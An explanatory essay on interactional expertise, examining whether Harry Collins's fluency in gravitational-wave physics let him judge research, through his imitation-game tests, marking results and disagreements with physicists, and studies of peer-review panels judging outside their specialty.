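# Whether fluency in a field's talk is enough to judge its research

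## What talking, doing and judging mean here

Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field, gained through long conversation with the people who work in it. It does not require the ability to do that work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, of Cardiff University, introduced the term in 2002 in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. They have since argued that much of the judging in science depends on it, because peer reviewers, project managers and specialist journalists often assess work they could not have done themselves. Whether such people judge soundly is a separate question and harder to settle.

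Collins is the best-documented example of a fluent outsider. He has followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space-time) for more than forty years, and he went to most of their conferences for about ten years from the mid-1990s. Collins recalls in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (2016) that by the late 1990s he could talk physics fluently with physicists, though he had never built apparatus, done calculations or helped to write a paper.

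In 2000 Collins argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect gravitational waves using instruments with four-kilometre arms. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) prints part of the transcript. Collins, borrowing from a disaffected LIGO scientist named Bob Spero, said that Barish could not build the big machines with confidence until someone had done more basic research on noise in a 40-metre prototype. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough, and that arms a hundred times longer would supply the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a configuration the big detectors would need to get enough light into their arms. It had not. Collins then asked whether some noise could depend on the configuration. Barish said of course it could, but he called this technical noise, which was boring,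 hard work and different from fundamental noise.

What should a physicist or a funder trust Collins to judge? His question was fair, and Barish conceded part of it. But the doubt behind it came from Spero, and Collins could not find out for himself whether the remaining noise was fundamental. In his 2004 book *Gravity's Shadow*, he wrote that nothing depended on his opinion, since Barish would act on his own judgment and be held responsible for it.

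### Fluency, skill and tacit knowledge

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Contributory experts normally also have interactional expertise, because they learn their craft partly through talk. Someone in Collins's position is therefore an interactional-only expert, which Collins and Evans call a "special interactional expert".

Collins argues that the gap between the two is narrower than it first looks, because no physicist practises the whole of physics. Each physicist masters one or two narrow specialties and coordinates with everybody else by talking. A novice who joins the field works in one specialty and the outsider in none, but both depend on conversation for the rest. The argument has some force, but working in one specialty may also teach a person things about error and difficulty that apply to neighbouring specialties, which we would overlook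 if we only counted specialties.

Much of what both sorts of expert know is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it fully. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, describe Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could spell out but for some practical reason do not, such as a step in a standard physics problem that isn't obvious. Somatic tacit knowledge lies in trained performance, in which Reyes-Galindo and Duarte include proficient work at a blackboard as well as bodily skill. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to the group, and a newcomer can get it only by immersion. A fluent outsider can plausibly claim to have the collective kind. The talking/doing gap is whatever a contributor can do or see that a fluent non-contributor cannot, and one would expect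 to find it in somatic knowledge. If blackboard work counts as somatic, the gap can exist in pure theory too.

Experience in one kind of work can also help a person judge or manage another. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, and Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later divided it into two kinds. A high-energy physicist who moves to a gravitational-wave project may bring technical knowledge that carries over, provided that he or she learns the new field's language. A manager may instead bring an understanding of scientists, and know how far to discount a scientist's claim that his own method is simple and everyone else's will fail. Most real examples of fluent outsiders are hard to interpret because people who referee or manage research have usually done research of some sort, and that experience, rather than their fluency, may explain why they judge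 well.

### Understanding a practice from talk alone

The philosophical idea is older than the term and starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, the shared ways of acting and speaking within which a group's concepts make sense. Collins and Evans hold that the acting and the speaking can be separated, and they call this the separation principle.

A community needs both talking and doing to form its concepts, but an individual can learn a concept from others without doing what they do. Human beings have a concept of chairs because their knees bend and they sit down; a society of talking lions would have no use for one. Someone who could never sit on a chair can still learn what a chair is from people who do. Collins imagined a lion cub that could speak and was raised among humans, which would come to recognise chairs "in spite of its funny legs". Collins (2004), in *Interactional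 expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a language depends on the form of its speakers' bodies, but that one member of the community can learn it without having such a body.

The argument needs two more premises. The first is that language is more than a set of statements, because otherwise a textbook would teach as much as ten years of conversation. Collins treats language as a social practice, with as much tacit knowledge as any other. The second is that the understanding in question is the kind people show in conversation, unlike the ability to ride a bicycle, which nobody learns by talking about it.

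So far the principle is fairly modest. Collins and Evans go further and say that understanding gained this way can match that of practitioners "when it comes to making technical judgements". The steps above make it plausible that an outsider could come to share a community's concepts, but they do not establish this stronger claim, because a person might share those concepts and still fail to spot a bad experiment.

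The first evidence about individuals came from the case of a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985 under the name Madeleine. She was almost totally disabled from birth and, by Sacks's account, completely fluent in speech. Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, used her case against the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers could not act intelligently because they had no bodies. Collins agreed with Lenat about the body, arguing that Madeleine had acquired her society's concepts with hardly any of its practices. Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that she did have a body, with a sense of front and back and so forth, and that this was crucial.

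In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Selinger challenged Collins to show how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought, but he held that Selinger's case required only a vestigial body. Dreyfus still held that full understanding takes bodily engagement. Granting Selinger's point changes nothing about judging research, since every referee has a body. Dreyfus's point is harder to set aside, because a referee who has never run the relevant kind of experiment lacks the engagement he had in mind. Sacks's account of Madeleine is little help in answering him. Collins and Evans themselves call it unreliable for their purpose, because Sacks wrote it for a different one, and being fluent in everyday speech is far from being able to assess difficult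 technical work.

Their strong interactional hypothesis nevertheless holds that, in principle, an interactional-only expert can become as fluent as a full contributory expert, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart. They call it a bold conjecture, the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim strong enough to invite refutation. They did not really believe it, and in 2007 they tested blind people to find where it failed. To their surprise, they found no limit. They now think the hypothesis needs modifying to allow for the effects of some congenital conditions on early brain development.

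Confirming or refuting the hypothesis is hard for practical reasons. A pass confirms it only if the person learned from talk alone, but a person who spends years with physicists also walks around their laboratories. Few outsiders have had every chance to become fluent, so a failure may only show that someone had too little exposure to the talk. When Ribeiro found that people more deeply immersed in practical work understood it better, Collins answered that they were likely to have been more immersed in the talk as well. The reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily a defender of the hypothesis can explain away a failure, which matters to anyone who would use the hypothesis to vouch for a referee.

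The usual test is the imitation game, a parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machine intelligence. In the original, a hidden man pretends to be a woman, a hidden woman answers as herself, and a judge questions both and tries to identify the woman. Collins and Evans replace women with whatever group they want to study. If judges do no better than chance, the pretender can talk as members do. Collins passed one such test posing as a gravitational-wave physicist. Most results, though, are pass rates for whole groups, which don't show what any one person can do, and Collins and Evans do not require someone to pass the test to count as having interactional expertise.

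The imitation game measures how closely someone resembles a community's members, whatever those members believe. Collins acknowledges that a person can be as much an expert in astrology as in astronomy, because on his account expertise is command of a community's practices, whether or not its beliefs are true. A perfect imitator of astrologers would pass as one of them and repeat all their mistakes.

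### How strict the definition should be

In 2002, Collins and Evans defined interactional expertise loosely, as enough "to interact interestingly with participants and carry out a sociological analysis". Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) wanted to return to a similar definition so that lay communities and other stakeholders with something useful to tell scientists would qualify. Goddiksen, in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), found the definitions inconsistent and needlessly vague, and saw no reason in principle why a person could not acquire basic interactional expertise from published sources. Selinger and Mix had made the opposite complaint earlier, in *On interactional expertise* (2004). They argued that Collins drew the category so widely that it treated activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators as equals.

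Collins and Evans resist the looser versions because they want a concept that can exclude people. Their test case is the parents who believed that the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) had caused their children's autism. Those parents had an enormous stake in the question and strong, engaging views, but no immersion in the research on vaccine safety. Goddiksen's students acquire expertise in classroom science, which differs from science at the research frontier. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte similarly argue that exercises can teach the tricks of the trade, but that people gain a sense of what the community regards as a relevant question only by living in it.

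Collins and Evans propose that a person with interactional expertise must at least know, without being told, which publications in the field its members find credible. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper that linked his early claims to have seen gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it, but someone who read only the journals could not have known this.

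Domain-specific discrimination is knowing which people and papers a field's members take seriously. Collins and colleagues describe scientists using it to settle disputes. Gravitational-wave physicists, for example, judged one another's results partly by the prestige of the experimenter's university, the experimenter's past failures and even nationality. A fluent outsider can learn all this and reach many of the same verdicts as insiders without checking any calculations, but those verdicts are only as reliable as the reputations they are based on.

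The strict definition is better for asking whether fluent people judge well, because we learn little about fluency from a half-fluent referee's mistakes. We can also test for the minimum fluency it requires before looking at anyone's verdicts, by giving people a stack of papers and asking which of them count. That makes it harder to claim, after a bad judgment, that the judge was never fluent enough.

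### Passing, judging, producing and deciding

Arguments about interactional expertise often run together four abilities that need different evidence.

| Ability | What would show it | Collins and LIGO in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing as a member | Members cannot pick the person out in conversation | Held his own against the director |
| Judging work | Later evidence bears out the person's verdicts | Raised a fair doubt, which the exchange did not settle |
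| Producing work | Results that the field can use | None |
| Having the right to decide | An office, and having to answer for the outcome | None |

Collins moves quickly from passing to judging. He writes that interactional expertise is more than talking the talk because it enables a person to make sound technical judgments, and he points to managers, reviewers and committees. In the meetings he watched, some of them at the US National Science Foundation, nobody did experiments or calculations. People only talked, at most reporting the results of such work. This is a useful observation about how institutions reach decisions, but it does not show that the decisions were sound, and many of the people in such meetings had presumably done scientific work of their own.

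Judging and producing are sometimes hard to tell apart. Collins and colleagues admit that they cannot yet classify literary criticism, where the practice is itself talk, or reviewers, who contribute to a field by assessing it.

Being able to judge research well does not give someone the right to decide, and officials who have that right sometimes approve grants in fields they cannot follow. Collins illustrated the distinction with a thought experiment in which strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, cause cancer. Physicists have rejected the claims that such strong waves exist, and the danger would not make those claims more likely to be true. But it would make a small remaining doubt worth acting on, and people with political responsibility would have to decide what to do. An interactional-only expert might then have a larger role in pointing out how much doubt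 remained. Even so, Collins and colleagues think that in many circumstances such a person should not hold the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility.

### Correctness, importance and promise

Research judgment covers whether a piece of work is correct, whether it matters, and whether a proposed line of work is promising. All three questions came up in the LIGO quarrel, where Barish and Collins disagreed about what the prototype's noise measurements established, how much configuration-dependent noise would matter in the large detectors, and whether more prototype research was worth doing first. Answering one question doesn't settle the others, since many correct results are trivial and a line of work that was reasonably judged promising can still fail.

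They also differ in how a judge's mistakes can be discovered. A failed replication or a gap in a proof can expose a mistake about correctness, sometimes quickly. Importance takes years to show in what other researchers use. Their choices depend partly on the field's tastes, so a fluent judge who shares those tastes will tend to look right. Promise is the hardest to check, because work that nobody funds often never gets done, leaving no result to compare with the judge's verdict.

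Fluency may help people judge whether research is important more than whether it is correct. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte cite Collins's view that, in gravitational-wave physics, someone like him would be more likely than a partly socialised graduate student to identify a relevant problem, "though perhaps not a relevant solution". Collins was describing his own case and had not measured it, but the claim is specific enough to test.

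## The sociologist who took and marked a physics test

Collins has twice answered written questions on gravitational-wave physics alongside people who work in the field. The second time he also marked the answers, including his own, so the results give some evidence of how well he could judge technical work as well as talk about it.

### Seven questions in 2006

In the earlier test, published in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which the sociologist Harry Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine more physicists in the field then received the paired answers without names and had to say which were Collins's. Collins (2017) reports in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that seven could not tell and two took him for the physicist.

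Several accounts on the web misreport the result, which was that seven judges could not tell Collins from the physicist. Rivelles (2006), in *Another hoax in physics?*, wrote that seven judges had chosen Collins, and so did Orzel (2006), in *An Enthusiastic Amateur is Worse Than Any Pro*. Back of Mind's *faking versus making*, written about twenty years later, says that all but one of the judges took the sociologist for the physicist. A news report from the time, *Faking it for physicists* (2006), gives the same figures as Collins. Seven votes for Collins would mean that physicists found him more convincing than one of their own, whereas seven undecided judges are what we would expect if he had simply learned to talk as they do. Collins also objects to the word "hoax", because he meant to demonstrate real understanding and the judges knew that one of the two people was him.

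Slides from the Cardiff School of Social Sciences reproduce four of the questions with both sets of answers. One question described an imaginary theory in which a passing wave makes a ring of particles grow and shrink while staying circular. Respondents had to say whether a laser interferometer, an instrument like LIGO's, could measure the effect. An ordinary gravitational wave stretches such a ring in one direction while squeezing it in the other, and the interferometer picks up the difference between its two arms. One respondent said yes, if the analyst added the changes in the two arms instead of subtracting them. The other said that it depended on where the wave came from, and described a plane of directions that would give no signal. Neither answer looks like something a person could write by repeating stock phrases. But the two respondents do not quite agree, and the judges only had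 to say who had written which answer, not whose physics was better.

When judges cannot tell two people apart, the questions may have been too easy. The Cardiff group's other imitation games give some reassurance, because they show that judges can catch a pretender. Each game's score in the slides is the number of right guesses minus wrong ones, divided by the total, so 0 means chance and 1 means that the judges were always right. People without perfect pitch who pretended to have it scored 0.73, so judges usually caught them. Colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision scored 0.05. Collins's score by the same formula is −0.22, from two wrong guesses and no right ones among nine judges, which is too small a sample to distinguish from chance. A better control would be somebody less immersed than Collins answering the same seven questions. The slides outline such tests, with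 Evans or an astronomer in Collins's place, but give no counts for them.

Collins and Evans themselves report that nobody could ask mathematical or algebraic questions, or personal ones such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD. The organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on substance. Most of these restrictions seem fair, since a supervisor's name doesn't show whether someone understands detectors. They may not have been enough, though. Orzel wrote that judges preferred Collins's answers because the physicist had used more jargon. He had the count wrong, so his explanation may be wrong too, but if he was right about the jargon, style still influenced some votes.

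The ban on mathematics is a bigger problem. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, suggested that a single mathematical problem would have distinguished the sociologist from the physicist. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists do no more mathematics when refereeing papers than in meetings. The reviewer found this so unlikely that he asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who assured him that mathematics was central to his work.

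Collins made a longer defence in a 2007 paper whose abstract appears among Cardiff University's *Publications*. He read a passage of physics without its mathematics, read it again after working through the mathematics, and compared the two readings. He also asked physicists how far they had followed the mathematics in the last paper they read. He concluded that physics needs mathematics but not every physicist has to be good at it.

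That may well be true of how physicists read, but it applies less to refereeing, because somebody has to check any derivation that a result depends on. A physicist who skipped the derivation on a first reading could go back and check it, whereas Collins could not. The 2006 test therefore leaves out much of what it takes to judge whether a theoretical paper is correct, but less of what it takes to judge whether the paper matters.

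### Eight questions in 2015

By 2015 Collins thought he was losing touch. He had once gone to most of the physicists' conferences, but in the previous three or four years he had been to about one meeting a year. He set up another test to see whether it would show.

A Cardiff physics professor wrote eight new questions. One was whether an analyst could separate the signals from two identical pairs of neutron stars that merged one second apart. Another was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. A third was what physicists should conclude if detectors ran for five years, through a supernova in our galaxy and 200 short gamma-ray bursts, and found nothing.

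This test included the comparisons that the 2006 result lacks. Collins answered the questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew about imitation games and Collins's work on gravitational waves. The markers received the nine people's 72 answers in random order. They gave an answer 4 points if its writer seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the writer seemed to understand it, 2 if the writer was unconvincing and 1 if the writer seemed not to know it. Each person's total could therefore range from 8 to 32.

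Four gravitational-wave physicists who had not answered the questions marked them. Two social scientists familiar with Collins's work also marked them, as did two who were not, and Collins himself. Collins gives these average totals:

| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 informed social scientists | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
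| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists gave their colleagues 27 points and Collins 25, or 3.4 and 3.1 per answer, both a little above "understands". They gave the astronomers 2.4 per answer and the informed social scientists 2.1, both just above "unconvincing". So even after drifting away from the field for several years, Collins answered much more like a specialist than the three astronomers did, though they were working scientists in a neighbouring field.

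The astronomers' low marks surprised Collins, because they were familiar with the subject. The one who did best told him that he had relied on seminars, semi-popular articles and papers he had read as a member of peer review and policy committees. Even so, his group finished only two points ahead of the social scientists. None of the three astronomers marked the test, so we cannot tell whether they would have been better at judging answers than at writing them. The Physics World reviewer would expect so, since he thought a physicist from another field would referee better than a fluent sociologist.

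### Collins as a marker

The marks Collins gave are the most useful part of the test for the question of judgment. A good marker should give specialists higher marks than non-specialists, and we can measure this by subtracting one mark from the other. The gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues 27 and the astronomers 19, a gap of 8 points. They gave the informed social scientists 17, a gap of 10. Using the gap also removes the effect of a marker who is severe with everybody, as Collins was.

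Collins later asked two more physicists to mark the answers. They worked on theoretical optics and particle physics at a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern. One gave the specialists 25, the astronomers 18, the informed social scientists 18 and Collins 19. The other gave 19, 18, 19 and 17. The table below shows the differences in scores for every marker or group of markers.

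| Marker | Specialists minus astronomers | Specialists minus informed social scientists | Specialists minus Collins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 gravitational-wave physicists | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Collins | 10 | 12 | −5 |
| 2 informed social scientists | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 other social scientists | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| One outside physicist | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| The other outside physicist | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Collins separated the specialists from the non-specialists at least as sharply as the specialists did. The specialists' gap of 8 points over eight questions means they rated their colleagues' answers about one grade higher, on average, than the astronomers' answers. For Collins the difference was about a grade and a quarter. His gaps were wider because he was especially hard on the non-specialists, so they don't make him a better marker than the physicists. But he could clearly tell good answers from poor ones. The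 social scientists who did not know his work could hardly do so, and thought everyone sounded about equally expert.

The informed social scientists fall in between, which fits the idea that judgment improves with exposure to a field's talk. Another possible explanation is that they knew the field partly through Collins. They gave him 27, as the physicists did, but may have been recognising a picture of gravitational-wave physics he had taught them.

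Collins's marks are open to doubt because he was one marker, he organised the test, and he had answered all the questions himself four months earlier. He recognised only two of his own answers when marking, but he gave himself 28, more than he gave anyone else and 3 more than the specialists gave him. He points out that people are bound to think their own answers right. The gaps of 10 and 12 don't include his marks for himself, so this problem doesn't affect them. The other doubts will remain until somebody repeats the test with more outsiders who are fluent in the field, preferably ones with no stake in the theory.

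The answers were also short, and the physicist who set the questions presumably knew what a good answer looked like. Sorting them is more like marking an exam than refereeing a new result. The test therefore gives evidence about whether someone can recognise correct statements of a field's accepted views, but almost none about whether they can judge the importance or promise of new research.

One of the two outside physicists barely told the groups apart, so training in physics doesn't guarantee that someone can mark answers in another specialty. The other separated specialists from non-specialists nearly as well as the specialist markers did, and was the only marker to put Collins firmly among the non-specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and suggests that stylistic features may have played a part.

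This physicist may instead have noticed something missing from Collins's answers that the specialists overlooked because they were used to hearing the subject discussed in those terms. We can't tell from one set of marks which explanation is right. The specialists' verdict was probably better, since they knew far more about the subject. But we would learn a good deal about the gap between talking about a field and doing research in it by asking another twenty outside physicists to mark the same 72 answers, which would take little effort.

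### An answer ten years out of date

Collins gave the three gravitational-wave physicists 23, four points less than their colleagues did, and went back to find out why. He attributed one low mark to his own carelessness and two others to having fallen behind. Without these mistakes, he thinks he would have given the physicists 25 or 26.

He looked most closely at the answers about the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector that its designers want to build underground and keep very cold. The question was which sources of noise these measures would reduce. Collins thought the main reason to build underground was to escape gravity gradients, small changes in the gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors when mass moves nearby. He was thinking mainly of air, whose density changes with the wind, and a fairly shallow tunnel would deal with that.

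He had been right a decade earlier. Since then, physicists had found that wind had little effect and had come to see tiny ripples in the earth's surface, caused by seismic noise, as the serious problem. Avoiding the ripples would mean going much deeper, which few people were planning to do because there were other ways to compensate. Collins shows the change with two review articles, one from 2000 that attributes gravity gradients to tides and weather, and one from 2011 that attributes them to seismic surface waves.

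When Collins read the physicists' answers, he believed that all of them were wrong and he was right. He could not tell from the answers that he was out of date, and he discovered it only after many inquiries. This is the most worrying result in either test for anyone who would rely on a fluent referee. In a referee's report, the same error would have counted against correct work, and an editor who could not follow the physics would have had little reason to doubt the report. The specialists' mark of 25 for Collins does not reflect this problem.

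Physicists who leave a field fall behind too. Working in the field probably offers some protection, since a person designing an underground detector would sooner or later have to calculate how deep to dig. Someone who relies on conversation has to keep talking to physicists to stay current. Collins believes that this kind of loss is inevitable for anyone who stops mixing with the community, but easy to repair. For instance, he had been weak on how a detector's performance at low frequencies affects its measurement of merging stars, and he says a short talk with a physicist would have corrected this. That seems plausible for the gaps he knows about, but the gravity-gradient error lasted as long as it did because he did not know there was anything to ask.

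### Knowing whom to ignore

Collins felt more strongly the loss of his domain-specific discrimination, or sense of whom to take seriously, which no short conversation could restore. In September 2015 LIGO recorded the signal that became the first detection of gravitational waves. Collins kept 104 of the emails that physicists exchanged in the first two days. They came from 45 people, and he knew roughly 20 of them. He thinks he would have known about 40 a few years earlier.

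This affected how Collins read the messages. When he remarked to one scientist that a colleague's argument seemed very weird, the scientist agreed, but added that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins did not know the colleague, so he could not tell how much to discount the argument. Another time, a physicist told him that a doubtful claim would be hard to dispose of because its author was clever, self-confident and too respected to brush aside. Collins knew that author and understood the point. Neither written test measured this kind of knowledge, because both removed the names.

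The gravitational-wave community ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper. When Collins asked physicists what they made of it, he discovered that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's earlier claims had drawn more attention. In 1992 he wrote to his representatives in Congress that his own much cheaper detectors made the big interferometers a waste of money. *Rejecting knowledge claims* recounts that physicists published formal refutations of Weber's papers that they would otherwise have ignored when, for example, his claims threatened LIGO's funding. By 1996 his credibility had fallen so far that nobody bothered to refute him. Yet the paper looked respectable, and in 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that it still passed the automatic screening used by arXiv, the server on which physicists post papers before publication.

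Collins had a chance to study the same behaviour directly in late 2010, when a physicist he calls John Clapham sent him a published paper. Clapham argued that LIGO could never work, because its laser light travels through a vacuum and the effect would appear only in a material medium. He wrote from the physics department of an established university, and one gravitational-wave scientist called the paper "professionally done". Collins still guessed that the field would treat it much as it had treated Weber's.

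He emailed the paper to a dozen gravitational-wave scientists, asking what they would do if a colleague had sent it to them. Ten replied, five of them very senior. None had heard of the paper, one had heard of Clapham, and two knew the journal, which they described as an outlet for work that could not get through normal refereeing. None intended to study the paper further. Some looked Clapham up on the web and found too few publications outside fringe journals to justify spending more time on him. One scientist said he had about 800 unread papers on his computer that he wanted to read, so he would not read work that looked incorrect.

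Collins, who lacked contributory expertise, correctly predicted how contributory experts would treat a technical paper. Later events also supported the verdict, since LIGO's evacuated interferometers detected gravitational waves five years afterwards. This was a success for fluency, but a limited one, because Collins foresaw how physicists would react, and they reacted largely to the author's record, the journal and the paper's appearance. If the field had been wrong about Clapham, Collins would have been wrong too. The scientist with 800 unread papers admitted that very good work slightly outside his own area also went unread, so the habits that protect a field from cranks must also make it miss some good ideas.

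People who read papers without knowing the field can do much worse. In 1999 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, told parliament that a large scientific literature raised doubts about the safety of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby. He urged members to look the literature up on the internet. The papers existed, but by then almost all mainstream scientists agreed on giving such drugs to pregnant women for short periods. Mbeki could not tell from the papers themselves which ones researchers had stopped taking seriously.

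Past achievement does not prevent this kind of mistake. Collins and Evans say that the scientists Peter Duesberg and Kary Mullis had out-of-date expertise and contributed to Mbeki's decision to withhold the drugs.

### When Collins disagreed with the physicists

In most of these examples Collins did well by agreeing with specialists, in his answers, his marks and his guess about Clapham. A referee or adviser who always agrees with the specialists adds very little. The harder test comes when a fluent outsider thinks the specialists are wrong, and Collins has described three such occasions.

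One was the gravity-gradient question, on which he was wrong. Another came when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis from his knowledge of physics and got into a heated argument with the physicists. Collins and Evans call the attempt "futile and, perhaps, misguided".

The third was his argument with Barry Barish about noise in the LIGO prototype. When Collins wrote it up, he stopped the transcript just after Barish's strongest point, that longer arms would supply the missing sensitivity. He added a note in capital letters challenging readers who had followed the science so far to think of a reply. If they could, he wrote, perhaps he hadn't needed to spend so long among the physicists. His own reply had been to ask about power recycling.

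The challenge makes a good point about the difference between following an explanation and knowing what to ask next. Still, much of what Collins brought to the argument came from insiders, and not only from Bob Spero. Collins also told Barish that Robbie Vogt, the previous director, had reported unexpected noise whenever the configuration changed. Collins knew which objections were serious and when to raise them, which takes considerable fluency, but he was relaying one side of a dispute among physicists to Barish, who was on the other side.

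The 2015 detection settles part of the quarrel in Barish's favour, because no unknown source of noise made the project fail. But it came fifteen years later, after a major upgrade of the detectors, and it does not show whether more work on the prototype would have saved time or money.

Collins did not think the argument gave him any say, and he wrote that decisions in so specialised a science should stay with the scientists at its core. Collins and Evans stress that his reasons concerned his role as an observer, not how much he knew. His record suggests that the limits of his knowledge are also a reason. He did not turn out to have seen something the physicists had missed in any of the three disagreements, though three is a very small number and we know of them only because he was candid enough to describe them.

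## Peer reviewers judging outside their own specialty

Journals and funding agencies can rarely find a reviewer who does exactly the work being assessed, so they ask someone in a related area. That person has usually not built the same instrument or read the same archive, but knows how people in the field talk about such work. Collins and Evans call this knowledge interactional expertise, and conclude that peer review and grant assessment "would be impossible" without it.

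Reviewers may need to be fluent in a field's talk to judge its research, but that doesn't show that fluency is enough. A referee has to know Portuguese to review a paper written in Portuguese, but knowing the language doesn't make someone a good referee. Reviewers nearly always have research experience as well, because editors choose people who have published related work. Finding out what fluency achieves by itself would require fluent referees who have never done research, and journals rarely appoint any.

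Collins and colleagues are inclined to count reviewing as contributing to a field, though the question is unsettled. If they are right, good reviewers are contributory experts by definition, so their successes can't be evidence of what fluency achieves without contributory expertise.

Michèle Lamont, a Harvard sociologist, has studied the panels that award fellowships. Collins commented on her 2009 book *How Professors Think* and suggested that panel members use a form of interactional expertise when they assess disciplines other than their own. Lamont (2010), in *Response*, was not sure that they do. She pointed out that the scholars on her panels were writers and researchers assessing skills they had mastered themselves. She also warned that the concept would lose its power if Collins stretched it to cover too many kinds of knowledge.

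### A physicist from another field

Richard Jones, an experimental polymer physicist at Sheffield University, reviewed *Rethinking Expertise* for Physics World in May 2008 and thought that Collins and Evans had picked the wrong kind of referee. According to Physics World's *Blog life* (2007), he also advised one of Britain's research councils on nanotechnology, so he had presumably seen some grant review from the funder's side.

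Jones argued that a physicist from a different field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game. The physicist would have experience of doing physics, a basic knowledge of the subject, and general skills in mathematics, instruments and data. He thought these would count for more than "a merely qualitative understanding" of what the specialists considered important.

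When a paper reports a faint signal, a physicist from another specialty may not know which teams have a history of false alarms, but can redo a rough calculation and notice if the stated error is too small. A sociologist fluent in the field's talk may know that specialists worry about understated errors, and may ask the authors about them, but will have to take their answer on trust.

Jones also complained that Collins and Evans had introduced referred expertise and then left it undeveloped. In the book they wrote that scientists "cannot speak with much authority at all outside their narrow fields of specialization". Jones replied that this could only be true if doing one kind of science taught a person nothing about the others. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with their account of peer review, in which scientists routinely assess work outside their narrow fields. Collins and Evans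 could answer that a reviewer's authority comes from learning the neighbouring field's language.

The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether a physicist with little fluency would referee better than a fluent person with no physics. In his 2015 marks, Collins separated specialists from non-specialists more sharply than either of the two outside physicists did, which is slight evidence against Jones. But the marks were for short answers to set questions, so they don't show who would do better with a new paper whose calculations need checking.

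Jones mentioned the review in *On expertise*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. In the comments, a reader who was about to sit on a fellowship panel said a colleague had told them that reviewers judge their own field more harshly than distant ones. This could be because people who know a subject can go straight to its weak point and aren't fooled by a confident style. But people who worry about unconscious bias usually expect interviewers to prefer what is familiar. Jones replied that it wasn't obvious which way the bias went.

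### How mixed panels reach decisions

Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow had already studied this in *Beyond blind faith* (2006), which covers 12 panels in five American fellowship competitions in the humanities and social sciences. They carried out 81 interviews, 66 with 49 panel members and 15 with chairs and program officers, the officials who run the competitions. Most interviews took place within days or weeks of the panel's meeting and lasted about an hour and a half. Fourteen of the 49 panelists were historians, eight came from English and only two from philosophy.

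All the panelists were active researchers, but for many proposals they had neither done that kind of work nor spent time among people who did. The panels therefore show how experienced academics cope without the fluency that Collins and Evans say a reviewer must have.

Panelists mostly coped by following customary rules. They deferred to whoever could claim expertise on a topic. They also gave each discipline the main say over proposals from its own members, which Lamont and colleagues call disciplinary sovereignty. And they practised methodological pluralism, trying to judge each proposal by the standards of the applicant's field. One panelist said he would not expect a political scientist's proposal to show the self-reflexivity he might look for elsewhere. In *Fairness as Appropriateness*, a later paper based on the same interviews, Mallard, Lamont and Guetzkow (2009) report that panelists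 saw this pluralism as what made their decisions fair. Earlier writers on peer review had assumed that a fair panel would apply the same general criteria to everyone.

A historian told an interviewer that she had wanted to contest what a colleague said about some of the proposals. But the colleague was a careful expert on Russia whom she respected, and would say that there were already eleven books on the subject in Russian and the proposal was banal. "Then I just sort of say that must be true," the historian said. She did not know the Russian literature, so she could judge whether her colleague was careful but not whether the proposal was original. An anthropologist who felt unable to judge any of the philosophy proposals always deferred to people with some expertise in that field.

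These outsiders were deciding whom to trust and hardly judging the work. Choosing the right person to trust is a useful skill, similar to the one Collins used when he predicted that physicists would ignore John Clapham's paper. But Collins could draw on what many physicists had thought of each other over many years, while a mixed panel may have only one specialist in the applicant's field. Lamont and colleagues point out that the other members don't know the discipline well enough to tell how idiosyncratic that specialist's verdict is. One historian was almost uncomfortable with so much deference, and remembered thinking, "I'm the only one here and I hope I'm doing this right."

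The rules also make mistakes hard to discover. Panelists regard doubts about their expert judgment as a breach of manners, and such breaches were the most common cause of conflict. For example, a geographer was angry with a political scientist over a proposal about how people use illness to mobilise protest. He wanted to know how many people were actually sick, and she thought this missed the point. She was probably right, but the same rule would also protect a bad proposal from relevant standards that the applicant's whole discipline had overlooked.

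The panels are a reason to weaken the claim that review would be impossible without interactional expertise. They awarded fellowships even though some members could not follow some of the proposals. For each proposal, they apparently needed at least one member who could follow it and whom the others were willing to believe.

### Generosity, severity and taste

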